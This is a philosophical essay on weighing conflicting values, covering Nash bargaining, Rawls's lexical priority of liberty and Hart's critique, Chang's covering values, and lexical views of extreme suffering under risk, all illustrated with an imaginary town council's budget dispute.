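The council might try to avoid comparing points by using only each member's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s, limits this approach. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a ranking for society can meet all three conditions listed in *Welfarist Control Design* (2026): if everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher too; society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's preferences always decide. Ana ranks the options irrigation, split, clinic, and Ben ranks them in reverse. Their rankings would be the same whether the split were worth 9 points to each of them or only 1, so the rankings leave out how much each member values the split, which is what the council most needs to know. Sen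 showed that other rules become possible once we can compare people's gains and losses in some way.

John Nash's bargaining solution, published in 1950, uses utilities but needs no common unit. It starts from the fallback, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. For each option, we multiply together each person's gain over the fallback. The option, or lottery between options, with the highest product wins. If both councillors have a fallback of 0, irrigation scores 10 × 0 = 0, the clinic scores 0 × 10 = 0, and the split scores 6 × 6 = 36. No lottery does better. If we double Ben's scale, the split scores 72 and still wins, because doubling one scale doubles every product.

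Now suppose a charity has promised to send a mobile clinic if the council fails to agree. Ben's fallback rises to 5 and Ana's stays at 0. Ben would now rather have no agreement than irrigation. The split gives him a gain of only 1, so it scores 6 × 1 = 6, and the clinic still scores 0. A lottery between the split and the clinic scores higher than either. If the clinic has probability *q*, Ana's expected gain is 6(1 − *q*) and Ben's is 1 + 4*q*. The product is highest when *q* is 3/8, and that lottery is worth 3.75 to Ana and 7.5 to Ben.

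Peitler and Schlag point out that Nash's solution can't come from a social ranking that obeys the expected utility axioms. The example shows why, since a lottery between the clinic and the split can't be better than both if independence holds, just as an average can't be higher than every number in it. The lottery also has a practical difficulty, because if the draw favours the clinic, Ana gets 0, which is no more than she would have had without an agreement, and she has no selfish reason to keep to it.

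Peitler and Schlag's own bargaining rule keeps the axioms. It drops any option that someone would refuse, then scores each person's fallback as 0 and their best remaining option as 1. With Ben's fallback at 5, the split scores 1 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. That total of 1.2 beats the clinic's 1, so the rule still chooses the split, although Ben's better fallback changes his scale.

The fallback works much like the weights that Harsanyi left open. When both fallbacks are 0, Nash's solution picks the option that wins with equal weights. When Ben's fallback is 5, Nash's solution picks a lottery that is among the best options only if Ana's weight is 0.4, the weight at which the split and the clinic tie. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats Harsanyi's weighted sum, the 0–1 method and Nash's product as versions of the same utilitarian rule, which differ in the unit they use to compare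 people.

In Nash's case, bargaining power determines the comparison. Ana's expected result fell from 6 to 3.75 because Ben had less to lose by walking away, even though the harvests and everyone's health stayed the same. She has a reason to accept 3.75, since it is better than nothing, but only as long as her fallback is poor. Francis I stood by his treaty over Milan only until he was free. Relying on bargaining power also gives both councillors an incentive to improve their own fallback, or damage the other's, before negotiating.

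## Rawls's strict priority of liberty: ranking values so that no weighing is needed

Ana and Ben could accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still argue about the weights. They could avoid this by ranking values strictly. The lower value would then only break ties, and nobody would have to decide how much of one value is worth a given amount of the other. Rawls, who rejected a single dominant end for a person's life, proposed a strict ranking for the principles of a just society, with basic liberties above wealth.

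### Dictionary order

"Lexical" is short for "lexicographical", meaning ordered as in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because *a* comes before *b*, even though its second letter is *z*. Second letters matter only when the first letters are the same, as in "baby" and "bell".

To apply this to values, we can write each option as a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is how much it provides of the higher value and *y* how much it provides of the lower. Then (*x*₁, *y*₁) ranks above (*x*₂, *y*₂) if either of these is true:

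- *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂
- *x*₁ equals *x*₂, and *y*₁ is greater than *y*₂

A third value would count only if the options tied on both of the others, and so on down the list.

A weighted sum can't reproduce a strict ranking, even if the higher value has an enormous weight. Suppose that clean water ranks strictly above income, and the sum counts a litre a day as worth $1 million. A thousandth of a litre is then worth $1,000, so an option that provides a thousandth of a litre less and $2,000 more scores higher in the sum, although the strict ranking places it lower. With a larger weight, the same mistake would occur at smaller differences in water.

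The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no cleverer formula would work either. If both values vary continuously, nobody can give every option a single number so that better options always get higher numbers. (In a footnote, Rawls makes the weaker point that no *continuous* function can do this.) The proof assumes that such a scoring exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Take any amount of water. That amount with $1 ranks above the same amount with no money, so there is a gap between their scores.
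2. The gaps for different amounts of water can't overlap. Two litres with no money ranks above one litre with $1, so the whole gap for two litres lies above the whole gap for one.
3. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so every gap contains one. Each amount of water therefore has a fraction of its own.
4. But there are more real numbers than fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. The possible amounts of water outnumber the fractions, so they can't each have one.

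The proof fails if the higher value comes in whole units. If a plan supplies *h* households with water and leaves *m* dollars over, we can score it as *h* + *m*/(*m* + 1). The fraction is always less than 1, so no amount of leftover money can make up for supplying one fewer household.

People can use a strict ranking without a formula, just as a clerk can file letters alphabetically without giving each name a number. But someone who ranks two continuous values strictly can't be unknowingly maximising some third quantity, because no single measure would rank all their options correctly. Their choices therefore can't be reduced to having more or less of one thing, as a value monist hopes every choice can be.

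### The priority problem

Rawls turned to lexical order to solve what he calls the priority problem. Most people accept several principles of justice, such as making a society's members better off and sharing things equally, and these principles conflict. Intuitionists, as he calls them, leave people to balance the principles by judgement. He doesn't think this is irrational, though he calls an intuitionist theory "but half a conception". Two people who balance the same principles differently have different conceptions of justice, and if neither can explain the weights, they have no arguments left to offer each other.

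Mill's solution was to have only one fundamental principle. Rawls keeps several and puts them in order. He imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, their talents and their idea of a good life. They know that they will probably weigh the principles differently once they return to their own positions, so they have reason to agree on the priorities beforehand. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that they would choose these two principles:

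- **Liberty:** everyone must have the same basic liberties, and these must be as extensive as they can be when everyone has them.
- **Inequality:** social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, and the better positions must be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity.

The liberty principle comes strictly before the inequality principle, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. Rawls's basic liberties include the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience, personal property, and protection from assault and arbitrary arrest. He leaves out the right to own factories and unlimited freedom of contract. Within the inequality principle, fair opportunity comes before the benefit of the least advantaged, and both come before efficiency and total welfare.

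A system of equal liberties is the same state of affairs for everyone who wants it, so Rawls's highest value easily passes the first test. Whether it passes the other three depends on how the ordering works in practice. Rawls hopes only to reduce our reliance on intuition, and he says a lexical order probably can't be strictly correct in general, though it may be a good approximation in important cases.

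### A top value that always decides, or one that rarely does

Rawls admits that a strict order seems to offend our sense of moderation, and that it suits only principles of a special kind. The principle ranked first must make definite demands that a society can meet in full, or the later principles will never apply. If the principle of utility came first, for example, a society could always look for a little more happiness and would never get to the other principles.

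The council's budget shows why this condition matters. Suppose the council ranks safe drinking water above everything else, and the pipe for the clinic would pass one farmhouse that relies on a polluted well.

| Plan | Households with safe water | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 900 | 10 | 0 |
| Clinic | 901 | 0 | 10 |
| Split budget | 900 | 6 | 6 |

If the aim is to supply as many households as possible, the clinic wins because of the farmhouse, and nothing else about the plans matters, even if irrigation is worth 10,000 points to Ana. Ties would be rare, so the council would hardly ever discuss harvests or health. If two plans could each supply any number of households from 851 to 950, with every number equally likely, they would tie only once in a hundred times.

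If the aim is to supply *at least* 900 households, all three plans pass, and Ana and Ben still disagree. Raising the threshold to 901 leaves only the clinic. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore decide whether Ben wins or the conflict stays unsettled, much as whoever set Harsanyi's weights could choose the winner.

As a compromise, the council might treat plans as tied when they differ by five households or fewer, since the engineers' estimates are not exact. But its preferences can then form a circle. Suppose three plans supply 900, 904 and 908 households, and that harvests are best with the 900 plan and worst with the 908 plan. The 900 plan beats the 904 plan on harvests, and the 904 plan beats the 908 plan the same way. But the 908 plan supplies eight more households than the 900 plan, so it wins on water, and every plan loses to one of the others. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported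 in 1969 that some people do choose in circles when they follow a rule like this.

A strict ranking creates a dilemma. If people can always do a little better on the highest value, it determines nearly every choice, often because of trivial differences. If they can satisfy it completely, it matters only when some option fails to satisfy it. Rawls accepts this second limitation because he thinks a society can secure the basic liberties and then move on to opportunity and wealth. Liberty then settles fewer conflicts than most people would expect of a highest value, but it still rules out many options.

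### Selling a liberty

Suppose a mining company offers to pay for both the irrigation system and the clinic if the council bans the local newspaper from criticising it. Ana and Ben would each get 10 points, even after subtracting what they lose from the ban. The deal has the highest weighted sum under Harsanyi's rule for any positive weights, and its Nash product is 100, compared with 36 for the split budget. Rawls's ordering requires the council to refuse, however much the company offers, because the ban would restrict free speech for the sake of wealth.

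The rule applies even though both councillors want the money. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, says that it holds even when the people who would gain are the same people whose liberties would be reduced. In his examples, a government may not take the vote away from a group because its members might block policies that would help the economy grow. It also may not conscript soldiers under a discriminatory law because that would be the least disruptive way to raise an army.

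The liberty principle also takes priority over Rawls's principle about inequality. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, imagines a law against promoting asceticism, justified on the ground that people who took the Gospels to heart would trade and produce less, leaving less to redistribute to the poor. The priority of liberty rules out this law. It also rules out a law against racist and sexist doctrines if the law's purpose is to stop employers from absorbing them and to make opportunities more equal.

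These verdicts are definite, and people can reach them without measuring anyone's welfare. They need to know only whether a proposal restricts a basic liberty and whether its purpose is to protect another one. The strict order therefore does well on the second and third tests when a proposal would trade liberty for wealth. Under Harsanyi's sum, the council would still have had to argue about how much wealth justifies the loss of liberty.

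According to Taylor, the political philosopher Brian Barry called the priority of liberty "outlandishly extreme". If the company's money would prevent hundreds of deaths and the ban covered only a single headline, many people would accept the ban, though the rule forbids it. Rawls softens the rule by applying it only under "reasonably favourable conditions", in which a society's wealth, culture and institutions allow people to exercise their liberties fully if the political will exists. He thought that the United States met these conditions, and that a country need not be especially rich to meet them.

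The priority of liberty doesn't settle Ana and Ben's original budget dispute, since neither irrigation nor a clinic takes away anyone's basic liberties. They could apply the inequality principle and ask which project would do more for the poorest residents, but Rawls designed his principles for a society's main institutions and says they don't cover dividing particular goods among known individuals.

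### Hart's objection: liberties conflict with one another

In 1973 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published a review that led Rawls to revise his theory. Hart argued that Rawls's rule that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty" was incomplete, because liberties often conflict and the rule doesn't determine which should give way.

Rawls used rules of debate as an example. If everyone speaks at once, nobody can make use of free speech, so a chairman limits when people may speak. Hart agreed that the limits are reasonable but denied that they create more liberty. In his view, people give up the freedom to speak whenever they like because they value a better discussion more, and the amount of liberty has little to do with it.

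The judgement of value is easy to overlook in rules of debate, because nearly everyone agrees about them, but it is much more obvious in limits on election spending. Suppose a rich landowner buys all the town's advertising space before an election. A spending limit would restrict his freedom of speech, but without one his neighbours would have much less chance to influence the result. Supporters and opponents of the limit can both claim to be protecting liberty for the sake of liberty. The US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in 1976 because they violated free speech, whereas Britain limits what candidates may spend.

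Hart, in a passage quoted in Marwah (2007), *Adjudicating the Basic Liberties*, says he can't see how asking what a representative citizen would prefer would resolve conflicts where "reasonable men may differ as to the value of conflicting liberties". People behind the veil of ignorance don't know whether they will be landowners, journalists or people who never vote. There may also be no right answer for them to discover, because some people care more about speaking freely and others about having an equal say.

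He had a related objection to the rule that liberty may be limited only for the sake of other *basic* liberties. Most legal systems restrict what newspapers may publish about people's private lives, but privacy isn't on Rawls's list. Taken literally, the rule would forbid any such restriction.

Hart also doubted that people behind the veil would rank liberty above wealth. Rawls expects them to compare the worst position each arrangement could leave them in. With the priority rule, they might be poor and unable to exchange a liberty they never use for money they would rather have. Without it, they might lose a liberty they treasure because most of their fellow citizens had traded it for wealth. Hart argued that they could not tell which would be worse without knowing what they cared about.

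### Rawls's reply: a fully adequate scheme

Rawls accepted that Hart had found two serious gaps in his theory. Rawls had not explained well enough why people behind the veil of ignorance would put liberty first, and he had given no satisfactory criterion for adjusting the liberties to one another. He tried to fill both gaps by starting from an account of what citizens are like.

On this account, citizens have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets them understand fair terms of cooperation and want to follow them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which lets them form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. Basic liberties are the social conditions people need to develop and use these powers over a lifetime. Freedom of conscience is basic because without it people could not freely form or revise a religious view.

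Rawls then changed the liberty principle to give each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme" of equal basic liberties, instead of "the most extensive total system". He denies that liberty as such has any priority, so nobody has to measure which system contains more liberty. According to Marwah, Rawls later explained that we can't maximise the use of the moral powers either. It would be absurd, for instance, to try to maximise the number of times people deliberately affirm their view of the good life.

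This revision moves liberty from one side of the dilemma to the other. If the aim is the most extensive system, someone can always ask whether a slightly different law would extend it further, just as the council could always look for one more household. A society can meet the standard of an adequate scheme, but more than one scheme may meet it.

Rawls makes the standard more exact by distinguishing between restricting a liberty and regulating it. Each basic liberty has a "central range of application", which the law must protect. Rules about who speaks when, or which group uses the town hall on Tuesday, only regulate speech, while a ban on arguing for a religious or political doctrine restricts it. The distinction answers Hart's point about debates fairly well, because people don't need to speak whenever they like to develop a sense of justice. It also explains what is wrong with the mining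 company's ban, which would stop people from discussing a question of public importance.

The distinction is less helpful with election spending. Rawls criticised the Supreme Court's decision because he thought that political liberties, unlike the others, should have "fair value", meaning that rich and poor citizens should have a roughly equal chance of influencing politics. That position is defensible, but he reached it by judging how much political equality matters compared with unlimited spending on speech. Hart said Rawls would need this kind of judgement, and the priority of liberty over wealth doesn't supply it.

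Rawls could add privacy to the list of basic liberties, perhaps as part of the integrity of the person. But he warns that a longer list gives weaker protection to the most essential liberties and may bring back the "indeterminate and unguided balancing problems" that the strict order was supposed to avoid. Every addition creates new conflicts within the highest value, and the strict order can't resolve them because it only ranks that value above others.

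### Choosing between adequate schemes

The number of adequate schemes depends partly on which liberties count as basic, and Rawls's test for this may be too strict. *What Are Basic Liberties?* interprets him as counting a liberty as basic only if it is *necessary* for the full use of the moral powers. Political satire would then be hard to include, because people can probably develop a sense of justice and a plan of life without it. Yet few liberals would call a scheme adequate if it allowed the government to ban satire.

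The paper proposes a looser test for which liberties are basic. It replaces the necessity condition with one about probability. It also counts a liberty as basic if restricting it would be an illegitimate use of political power, except where the restriction serves the overall balance of liberties. This test would protect satire, but people would have to agree on how high the probability must be and what makes political power legitimate before they could agree on the list of basic liberties.

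Marwah argues that even a settled list of liberties would leave the most serious conflicts open. Two schemes might both protect the central range of every liberty, but one might give more room to private life and the other to political participation, or only one might include special rights for a cultural minority. Since both are adequate, the liberty principle can't rank them, but they will suit different ways of life. Marwah cites the political theorist Amy Gutmann, who asks whether a state may ban pornography to secure women's equal freedom, and whether it may limit a woman's liberty to protect a fetus in the second trimester.

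Rawls expected to leave such questions open. In his theory, a constitutional convention, a legislature and the courts specify the liberties in turn, as they learn more about their society. He even leaves the choice between private and social ownership of industry to this process. Marwah replies that people most need a theory of justice for these disputes. He also thinks disagreement about the basic liberties is especially dangerous, because these liberties are supposed to be the fair terms on which citizens cooperate.

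Marwah is right that the theory gives no verdict here, but he probably overstates the danger. People often live under a constitution they would have written differently, and someone who wanted stricter limits on campaign spending can still recognise that her opponents care about free speech. The losing side also keeps its vote, its newspapers and its churches, which matters a great deal because it can then go on arguing. But the highest value only narrows the choices. A court or legislature ends the dispute for the time being, and citizens accept its decision because of the institution's authority.

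### Why liberty should come first

A resident who wanted the mining company's money could understand Rawls's ordering and still ask for a reason to accept it. In *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, Taylor (2003) finds three arguments for this ordering in *A Theory of Justice* and thinks only one of them can justify a strict priority for every basic liberty.

According to the argument from self-respect, people find it hard to respect themselves if their society ranks them below others, and equal basic liberties give everyone the same public standing even when incomes differ. Taylor grants that this is a strong case for *equal* liberties, but he objects that a small restriction on everyone would not lower anyone's standing. His example in the later essay is a ban on Holocaust denial for the sake of political stability. He says Rawls commits the "inference fallacy" by concluding that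 liberties have absolute priority because they serve a very important interest. People can value something highly and still give up a little of it for something else.

Another argument is that people behind the veil shouldn't make an agreement they might find impossible to keep. A believer who thinks she risks damnation unless she worships in a certain way may be unable to obey a law against it, and people behind the veil don't know whether they will have such beliefs. Taylor thinks this argument works for religious liberty and for control over one's own body, since few people could accept a law that let the state take a kidney from them. It works less well for speech, because stable democracies differ in how they restrict pornography and the promotion of racial hatred, and their citizens manage to live with these laws.

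Taylor prefers what he calls the hierarchy argument. It holds that free people want to achieve their aims but have a higher interest in being able to form and revise those aims freely. If this interest has strict priority over achieving any particular aim, then the liberties it requires have strict priority over money, which mostly serves particular aims. Taylor appeals to Kant's idea of autonomy to explain why this interest should come first. Someone who can stand back from her desires and arrange them into a plan of life governs herself, and sacrificing this ability would mean living by impulse, as other animals do.

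This avoids the inference fallacy, but only by claiming absolute priority for something more abstract. Suppose a mother accepts a very slight limit on what she may read in return for an operation her child needs. She has considered her aims and decided which matters most, and this is exactly the ability Taylor wants to protect. If even the slightest threat to autonomy must outweigh her child's health, autonomy decides the matter just as the extra household decided the council's budget.

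Taylor's argument also permits some trades that Rawls's rule seems to forbid. He thinks that nothing can compensate for controls on the content of speech, because people must be able to discuss every subject. Protection against arbitrary arrest supports autonomy less directly. In the 2014 essay, Taylor says a society might save money by slightly weakening the rights of suspects and make up for the loss to autonomy by subsidising the media. Beyond a basic minimum, he leaves such choices to later lawmakers. The right to vote is even harder to defend on the grounds that it supports autonomy. If a random tenth of the population voted in each election, politicians would have much the same reasons to respect everyone's civil liberties, and the other nine-tenths would save their time. Taylor therefore suggests basing the right to vote on people's interest in exercising their sense of justice.

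He also argues that people can't form a plan of life without schools, some leisure, and access to information, so the priority of liberty applies only once a society can afford these. Until then, the society may restrict liberties if that is the best way to reach that level of wealth. After that, it may not restrict them to help people *achieve* their plans, for example by funding professional training or grants to artists. This condition makes the priority easier to accept in very poor countries, but two people who agree on the principle could still disagree about whether their own country is rich enough for it to apply.

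Taylor also concludes in the earlier paper that the hierarchy argument doesn't fit Rawls's later work. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wanted a conception of justice that citizens could accept without sharing a complete moral philosophy, and the Kantian ideal of autonomy belongs to such a philosophy. A devout farmer may not want to revise his aims, and may think his neighbours would be better off if they revised theirs less. Rawls can give him a good reason to put freedom of worship strictly first, because he might one day live among a hostile majority, but it is much harder to give him a reason to turn down a clinic so that the newspaper can keep criticising the mine.

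## Suffering as the one final value: does weighing require a common currency?

Rawls ranked liberty strictly above wealth so that citizens wouldn't have to weigh one against the other. Someone who thinks weighing is unavoidable might instead conclude that if we can weigh two values at all, perhaps we already measure both by a third thing, and that third thing is all we ultimately care about.

This argument came up on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, in response to an essay there claiming that no mentally healthy person has only one final value. In *All of Teo Ajantaival's Comments + Replies*, Ajantaival objects that he sees no way to bring harmony between minds, or within one, except by resolving every conflict in a single currency. He argues that to weigh two final values, we have to compare them along a shared dimension, as scales compare objects by mass. But then either we can translate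 one value into the other or both are means to a third, so in his view they were not two separate final values.

His candidate for the single value is the prevention of suffering. He holds that "only suffering ultimately matters", and that friendship, knowledge and the rest matter to the extent that they help prevent it. He still expects people with this aim to stay alive, partly because those who have survived suffering may be good at understanding and relieving it in others.

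The aim is agent-neutral, so everyone who holds it wants the same thing. If Ajantaival is right about weighing, the aim also applies to people who think they care about several things, because they must already have a single final value without knowing it.

### Conflicts that end without a common currency

Another forum member replied by describing a simple imaginary mind. It normally wants to play games. When its blood sugar is low it wants food, when it is in danger it wants to run away, and when it is both hungry and in danger it wants to freeze. This mind has several final values and never gets stuck between them. Evolution may have favoured these rules because they were useful on average, but the mind isn't maximising anything when it follows them, not even its own survival. The forum member added that governments resolve conflicts in much the same way. Parliamentary procedure, voting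 systems and tradition all affect the result, and nobody works out which option does best on some higher value.

The reply shows that a mind can act without a common currency. Ana and Ben's council can also choose a budget without a common currency if its chair has a casting vote. But the vote only ends the dispute, and doesn't give Ana a reason to think the chair chose well.

In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang sets aside a more refined version of this approach for a similar reason. Some philosophers say that one value outweighs another if a neutral procedure, such as careful and well-informed reflection on one's desires, would favor it. Chang sides with critics who say that a procedure with no values built into it can't establish what we *ought* to do. The imaginary mind has a simple form of this problem. If it freezes when running would have saved it, its rules give us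 no basis for calling that a mistake.

Someone on the forum also challenged more directly the idea that suffering is behind everything we want. Suppose that suffering comes from conflict between parts of the mind, and that a person has only two parts, one that wants to make art and one that wants to see friends. The parts agree to spend 30 percent of the time on art and 70 percent on friends. This ends the conflict and therefore the suffering, but she still paints and visits her friends. The psychology is speculative, and a burn seems to hurt without any inner conflict. But it is easy to imagine someone who is free of suffering and still wants to do things, which is hard to explain with Ajantaival's theory.

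### What a comparison needs

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, accepts something close to Ajantaival's starting point, that every comparison must be made with respect to a covering value. We can't say whether Wittgenstein or A. J. Ayer is the better choice until we know what we are choosing them for. We should pick Wittgenstein for philosophical talent, but Ayer to entertain the guests at a cocktail party.

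But a covering value doesn't have to supply a unit. Chang calls two things incommensurable if no common scale of units can measure them precisely, and incomparable if we can't compare them at all. Mineralogists rank stones by which scratches which, so they know diamond is harder than quartz without having to say how much harder. Similarly, we may be able to tell that a great kindness matters more than a small convenience without knowing how many conveniences it is worth.

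Chang also argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every possible comparison. Suppose a woman can't say whether a career in law would be better or worse for her than a career in music. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Chang would say that the careers are "on a par". They are comparable, but a common currency couldn't describe how they compare, because with any two sums of money, either one is larger or they are equal.

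Values can also fall under a covering value without being means to it. In Chang's main example, a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Aye is quite original but knows little about the history of the subject, while Bea is extremely unoriginal and knows slightly more history. The department should obviously hire Aye, and Chang thinks this is because Aye has more philosophical talent. Originality and a sense of history are both parts of philosophical talent, just as health is part of well-being. A department can care about original philosophy for its own sake and still weigh it against historical knowledge, so Ajantaival is wrong that the covering value must be an end to which the other two are means.

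Different conflicts can also have different covering values. Suppose a runner near the end of a marathon sees a stranger drowning. She should stop to help, and philosophical talent is irrelevant to why. Chang argues that some more inclusive value must have both saving a life and winning the race as parts, though we have no name for it. Chang coins "prumorality" as a placeholder for whatever matters in conflicts between morality and self-interest, which may differ from case to case. The runner can make the right choice without thinking about that value.

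It's reasonable to be suspicious of values that nobody can name. Many philosophers hold that moral and personal values determine their own relative weights, as two physical forces do when they act on the same object. Some add that circumstances help fix the weights. Chang replies that circumstances can't do this alone, because something has to explain why a given fact makes one value count for more. Ajantaival's argument fails either way, because weighing either requires no third value or, on Chang's view, requires one that includes the other two.

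Reiff (2014), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, offers him some support by denying that values can be comparable without being commensurable. If Reiff is right, anyone who can compare two values must have a common scale for them. But Reiff also argues that morality as most of us know it presupposes that many important values are incommensurable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single scale.

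Even a common scale would not prove that there is only one final value. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem put everything Ana wants on one scale, but they only describe her preferences for things like good harvests. She doesn't want the utility numbers themselves.

### Two people with the same covering value

Chang explains how one person can weigh several final values. Ajantaival also wanted harmony between different minds, and covering values help much less with that.

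The choice between Aye and Bea is easy because Aye is far ahead on one part of philosophical talent and only slightly behind on the other. Suppose Bea withdraws and the department considers Cee, who is fairly original and a superb historian. One member of the committee thinks originality matters most in a philosopher, and another thinks a sense of history does. Both sincerely want to hire the more talented candidate, but the first votes for Aye and the second for Cee.

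If Chang is right, the nature of philosophical talent may determine which of them is correct. But neither can win the argument by appealing to talent, since they disagree about how much each part contributes to it. They may even be using one name for two slightly different values. Without a name, they would find it even harder to tell whether they were talking about the same thing. Ana and Ben have the same problem with "best for the town".

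Ajantaival might say this is why the highest value should have no parts to disagree about. But suffering comes in different kinds, even if it has no parts in Chang's sense. Ben might think a day of migraine is worse than a month of loneliness, and Ana might think the reverse. To use suffering as a currency, they would need an exchange rate between the two and weights for comparing one person's suffering with another's. They could disagree about both even if they cared about nothing but suffering.

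### Torment and stubbed toes

Some people who give suffering special importance deny that any exchange rate exists for the worst of it. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* dismisses the simple view that only avoiding pain matters, because it would put preventing a pinprick ahead of any amount of happiness. The paper takes lexical threshold views more seriously, and names Simon Knutsson and Brian Tomasik among their defenders. These views hold that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld has similarly argued that a certain intensity and duration of extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering.

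A common objection to such views is the sequence argument. An hour of torture is plausibly less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times as long. That pain is plausibly less bad than one that is slightly milder again and another hundred times longer, and so on. After thirty steps, say, the pain is no more intense than a stubbed toe, and it lasts 10⁶⁰ hours. If each step made things worse, that much toe-stubbing is worse than an hour of torture. To avoid this conclusion, it seems, a defender of lexical priority has to find a step at which a slightly milder pain could never be worse, however long it lasted, and any such break looks arbitrary.

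Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, replies that no such break is necessary. He relies on a result that Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2015, which distinguishes two ways for one bad thing to be worse than another:

- Strong inferiority: a single instance of the first is worse than any number of instances of the second.
- Weak inferiority: some number of instances of the first is worse than any number of instances of the second.

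One of Vinding's examples compares a second of having stubbed one's toe hard with a second of torture. Suppose that three seconds of torture are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, but one or two seconds are not. We can then rank four experiences from mildest to worst: one second of a stubbed toe, one second of torture, two seconds of torture, and three seconds of torture. Enough repetitions of each are worse than a single instance of the next, so there is no sharp break between neighbours, even though no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torture.

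Trading down from the end of this list shows what went wrong with the sequence argument. Two lots of two seconds are worse than three seconds, and five lots of one second are worse still. The last trade would have to replace all five seconds of torture with toe-stubbing. Enough toe-stubbing would be worse than any one of those seconds, but no amount is worse than all five. The sequence argument depends on the assumption that if we can trade one instance, we can trade any number of them, and a defender of lexical priority can reject that.

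Vinding mentions that a view like this can be given numbers by letting the badness of the milder thing level off as the amount grows. (He applies this to numbers of bad lives.) Suppose each second of torture counts for 4 points and *n* seconds of a stubbed toe count for 10*n*/(*n* + 10), which approaches 10 without reaching it.

| Suffering | Badness |
|---|---|
| 1 second of torture | 4 |
| 7 seconds of a stubbed toe | 4.1 |
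| 2 seconds of torture | 8 |
| 41 seconds of a stubbed toe | 8.04 |
| 1,000,000 seconds of a stubbed toe | 9.9999 |
| 3 seconds of torture | 12 |

The third second of torture adds 4 points, just like the others, and differs only in taking the total past a limit that toe-stubbing can't reach.

This is a good answer to the sequence argument, but the ceiling makes later pains add much less badness than earlier ones. On these figures, the first second of a stubbed toe adds about nine billion times as much badness as the millionth. That might be believable within one life. If the seconds belong to different people, though, the millionth person's pain counts for almost nothing because so many others have already stubbed their toes. It hurts her just as much as it hurt them, so she has a legitimate complaint.

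Vinding's reply also leaves a lot for people to disagree about. He points out that torture might outweigh every amount of mild pain only if one person suffers it, perhaps without interruption, or it might not matter who suffers it or when. Suppose that three people each face one second of torture. If the seconds add up across people, no amount of toe-stubbing is worse, but if a single person must suffer them all, some amount is. Two people who agree that extreme suffering comes first could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and they could also do so by choosing different thresholds.

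### When the worst outcome is only possible

People usually choose between options that carry different risks, and rarely between certain torture and a certain stubbed toe. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that theories with lexical priorities, in which one value outweighs any amount of another, can't deal with risk sensibly. His argument applies to absolute rights as well as to suffering.

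Suppose it is wrong to cause extreme suffering for the sake of any lesser benefit. How likely must the suffering be for the prohibition to apply? If any chance above zero is enough, people can hardly do anything. Courts could never punish anyone, because they might punish an innocent person, and nobody could visit a friend, because they might pass on a deadly disease. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, raise the same problem for a robot whose top priority is "do not kill". The robot might refuse to drive out for coffee because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. If the prohibition applies only when the harm is certain, people can ignore it, because hardly anything is certain.

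It seems more sensible to set a threshold between these extremes. Suppose the council may approve a project only if its chance of causing someone extreme suffering is below 10 percent. It is considering a quarry and a chemical plant. Each has a 6 percent chance of an accident that would leave a worker in agony, and the two risks are independent. The council may therefore approve the quarry, and it may approve the plant. But the chance of at least one accident if it approves both is

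1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.1164

or 11.64 percent, which is over the limit. If the council votes on the projects separately, it may build both, and if a single motion covers both, it may not. The workers face the same danger in either case. Whoever writes the agenda can decide the outcome, so two councils could apply the same rule to the same facts and reach different verdicts.

Applying the threshold to everything a person does over a lifetime would create another problem, because small risks add up. Someone who takes an independent risk of one in a thousand every week passes a cumulative risk of 10 percent after 106 weeks, or about two years. After that, the rule would forbid her to take even the smallest risk for the sake of anything else.

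Chad Lee-Stronach replies that defenders of lexical priority don't need a threshold if they use lexicographic expected value. They choose the option with the lowest expected amount of extreme suffering and consider lesser values only to break ties. Suppose that each accident would injure one worker. The quarry and the plant each add 0.06 expected victims, so together they add 0.12, whether the council holds one vote or two. The rule also doesn't forbid everything, because some option always has the lowest expected amount of suffering. If the plant would make a painkiller that spares more people from agony than its accidents would injure, the council should build it.

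So the method removes the inconsistency, but lesser values almost never affect the decision. If one site for the clinic has 0.0600 expected victims and another has 0.0599, the council has to choose the second, even if the first would treat ten thousand more patients for painful but milder conditions. One farmhouse's water supply determined the council's budget in the same way. Rawls could avoid this problem because he thought a society can secure the basic liberties in full, but nobody can reduce the risk of extreme suffering to zero.

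It also makes the verdict depend on the least reliable part of the evidence. Ana and Ben might agree that extreme suffering comes first, and about everything else that matters in the town. They can still end up on opposite sides if she estimates 0.0599 victims for a site and he estimates 0.0601, and no engineer could tell them which estimate is right.

The version in which mild pain levels off avoids this, because it puts all suffering on one numerical scale. But it no longer gives extreme suffering priority when that suffering is merely possible. With the table's figures, a 10 percent chance of three seconds of torture counts for 1.2 points, while two seconds of a stubbed toe count for about 1.7. Someone who chose by expected badness would accept that risk to spare one person the stubbed toe. Different figures would make the trade less shocking, but a small enough chance of torture would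 always be worth taking. Many people drawn to lexical views would find that hard to accept.

### Asking someone to give up her other values

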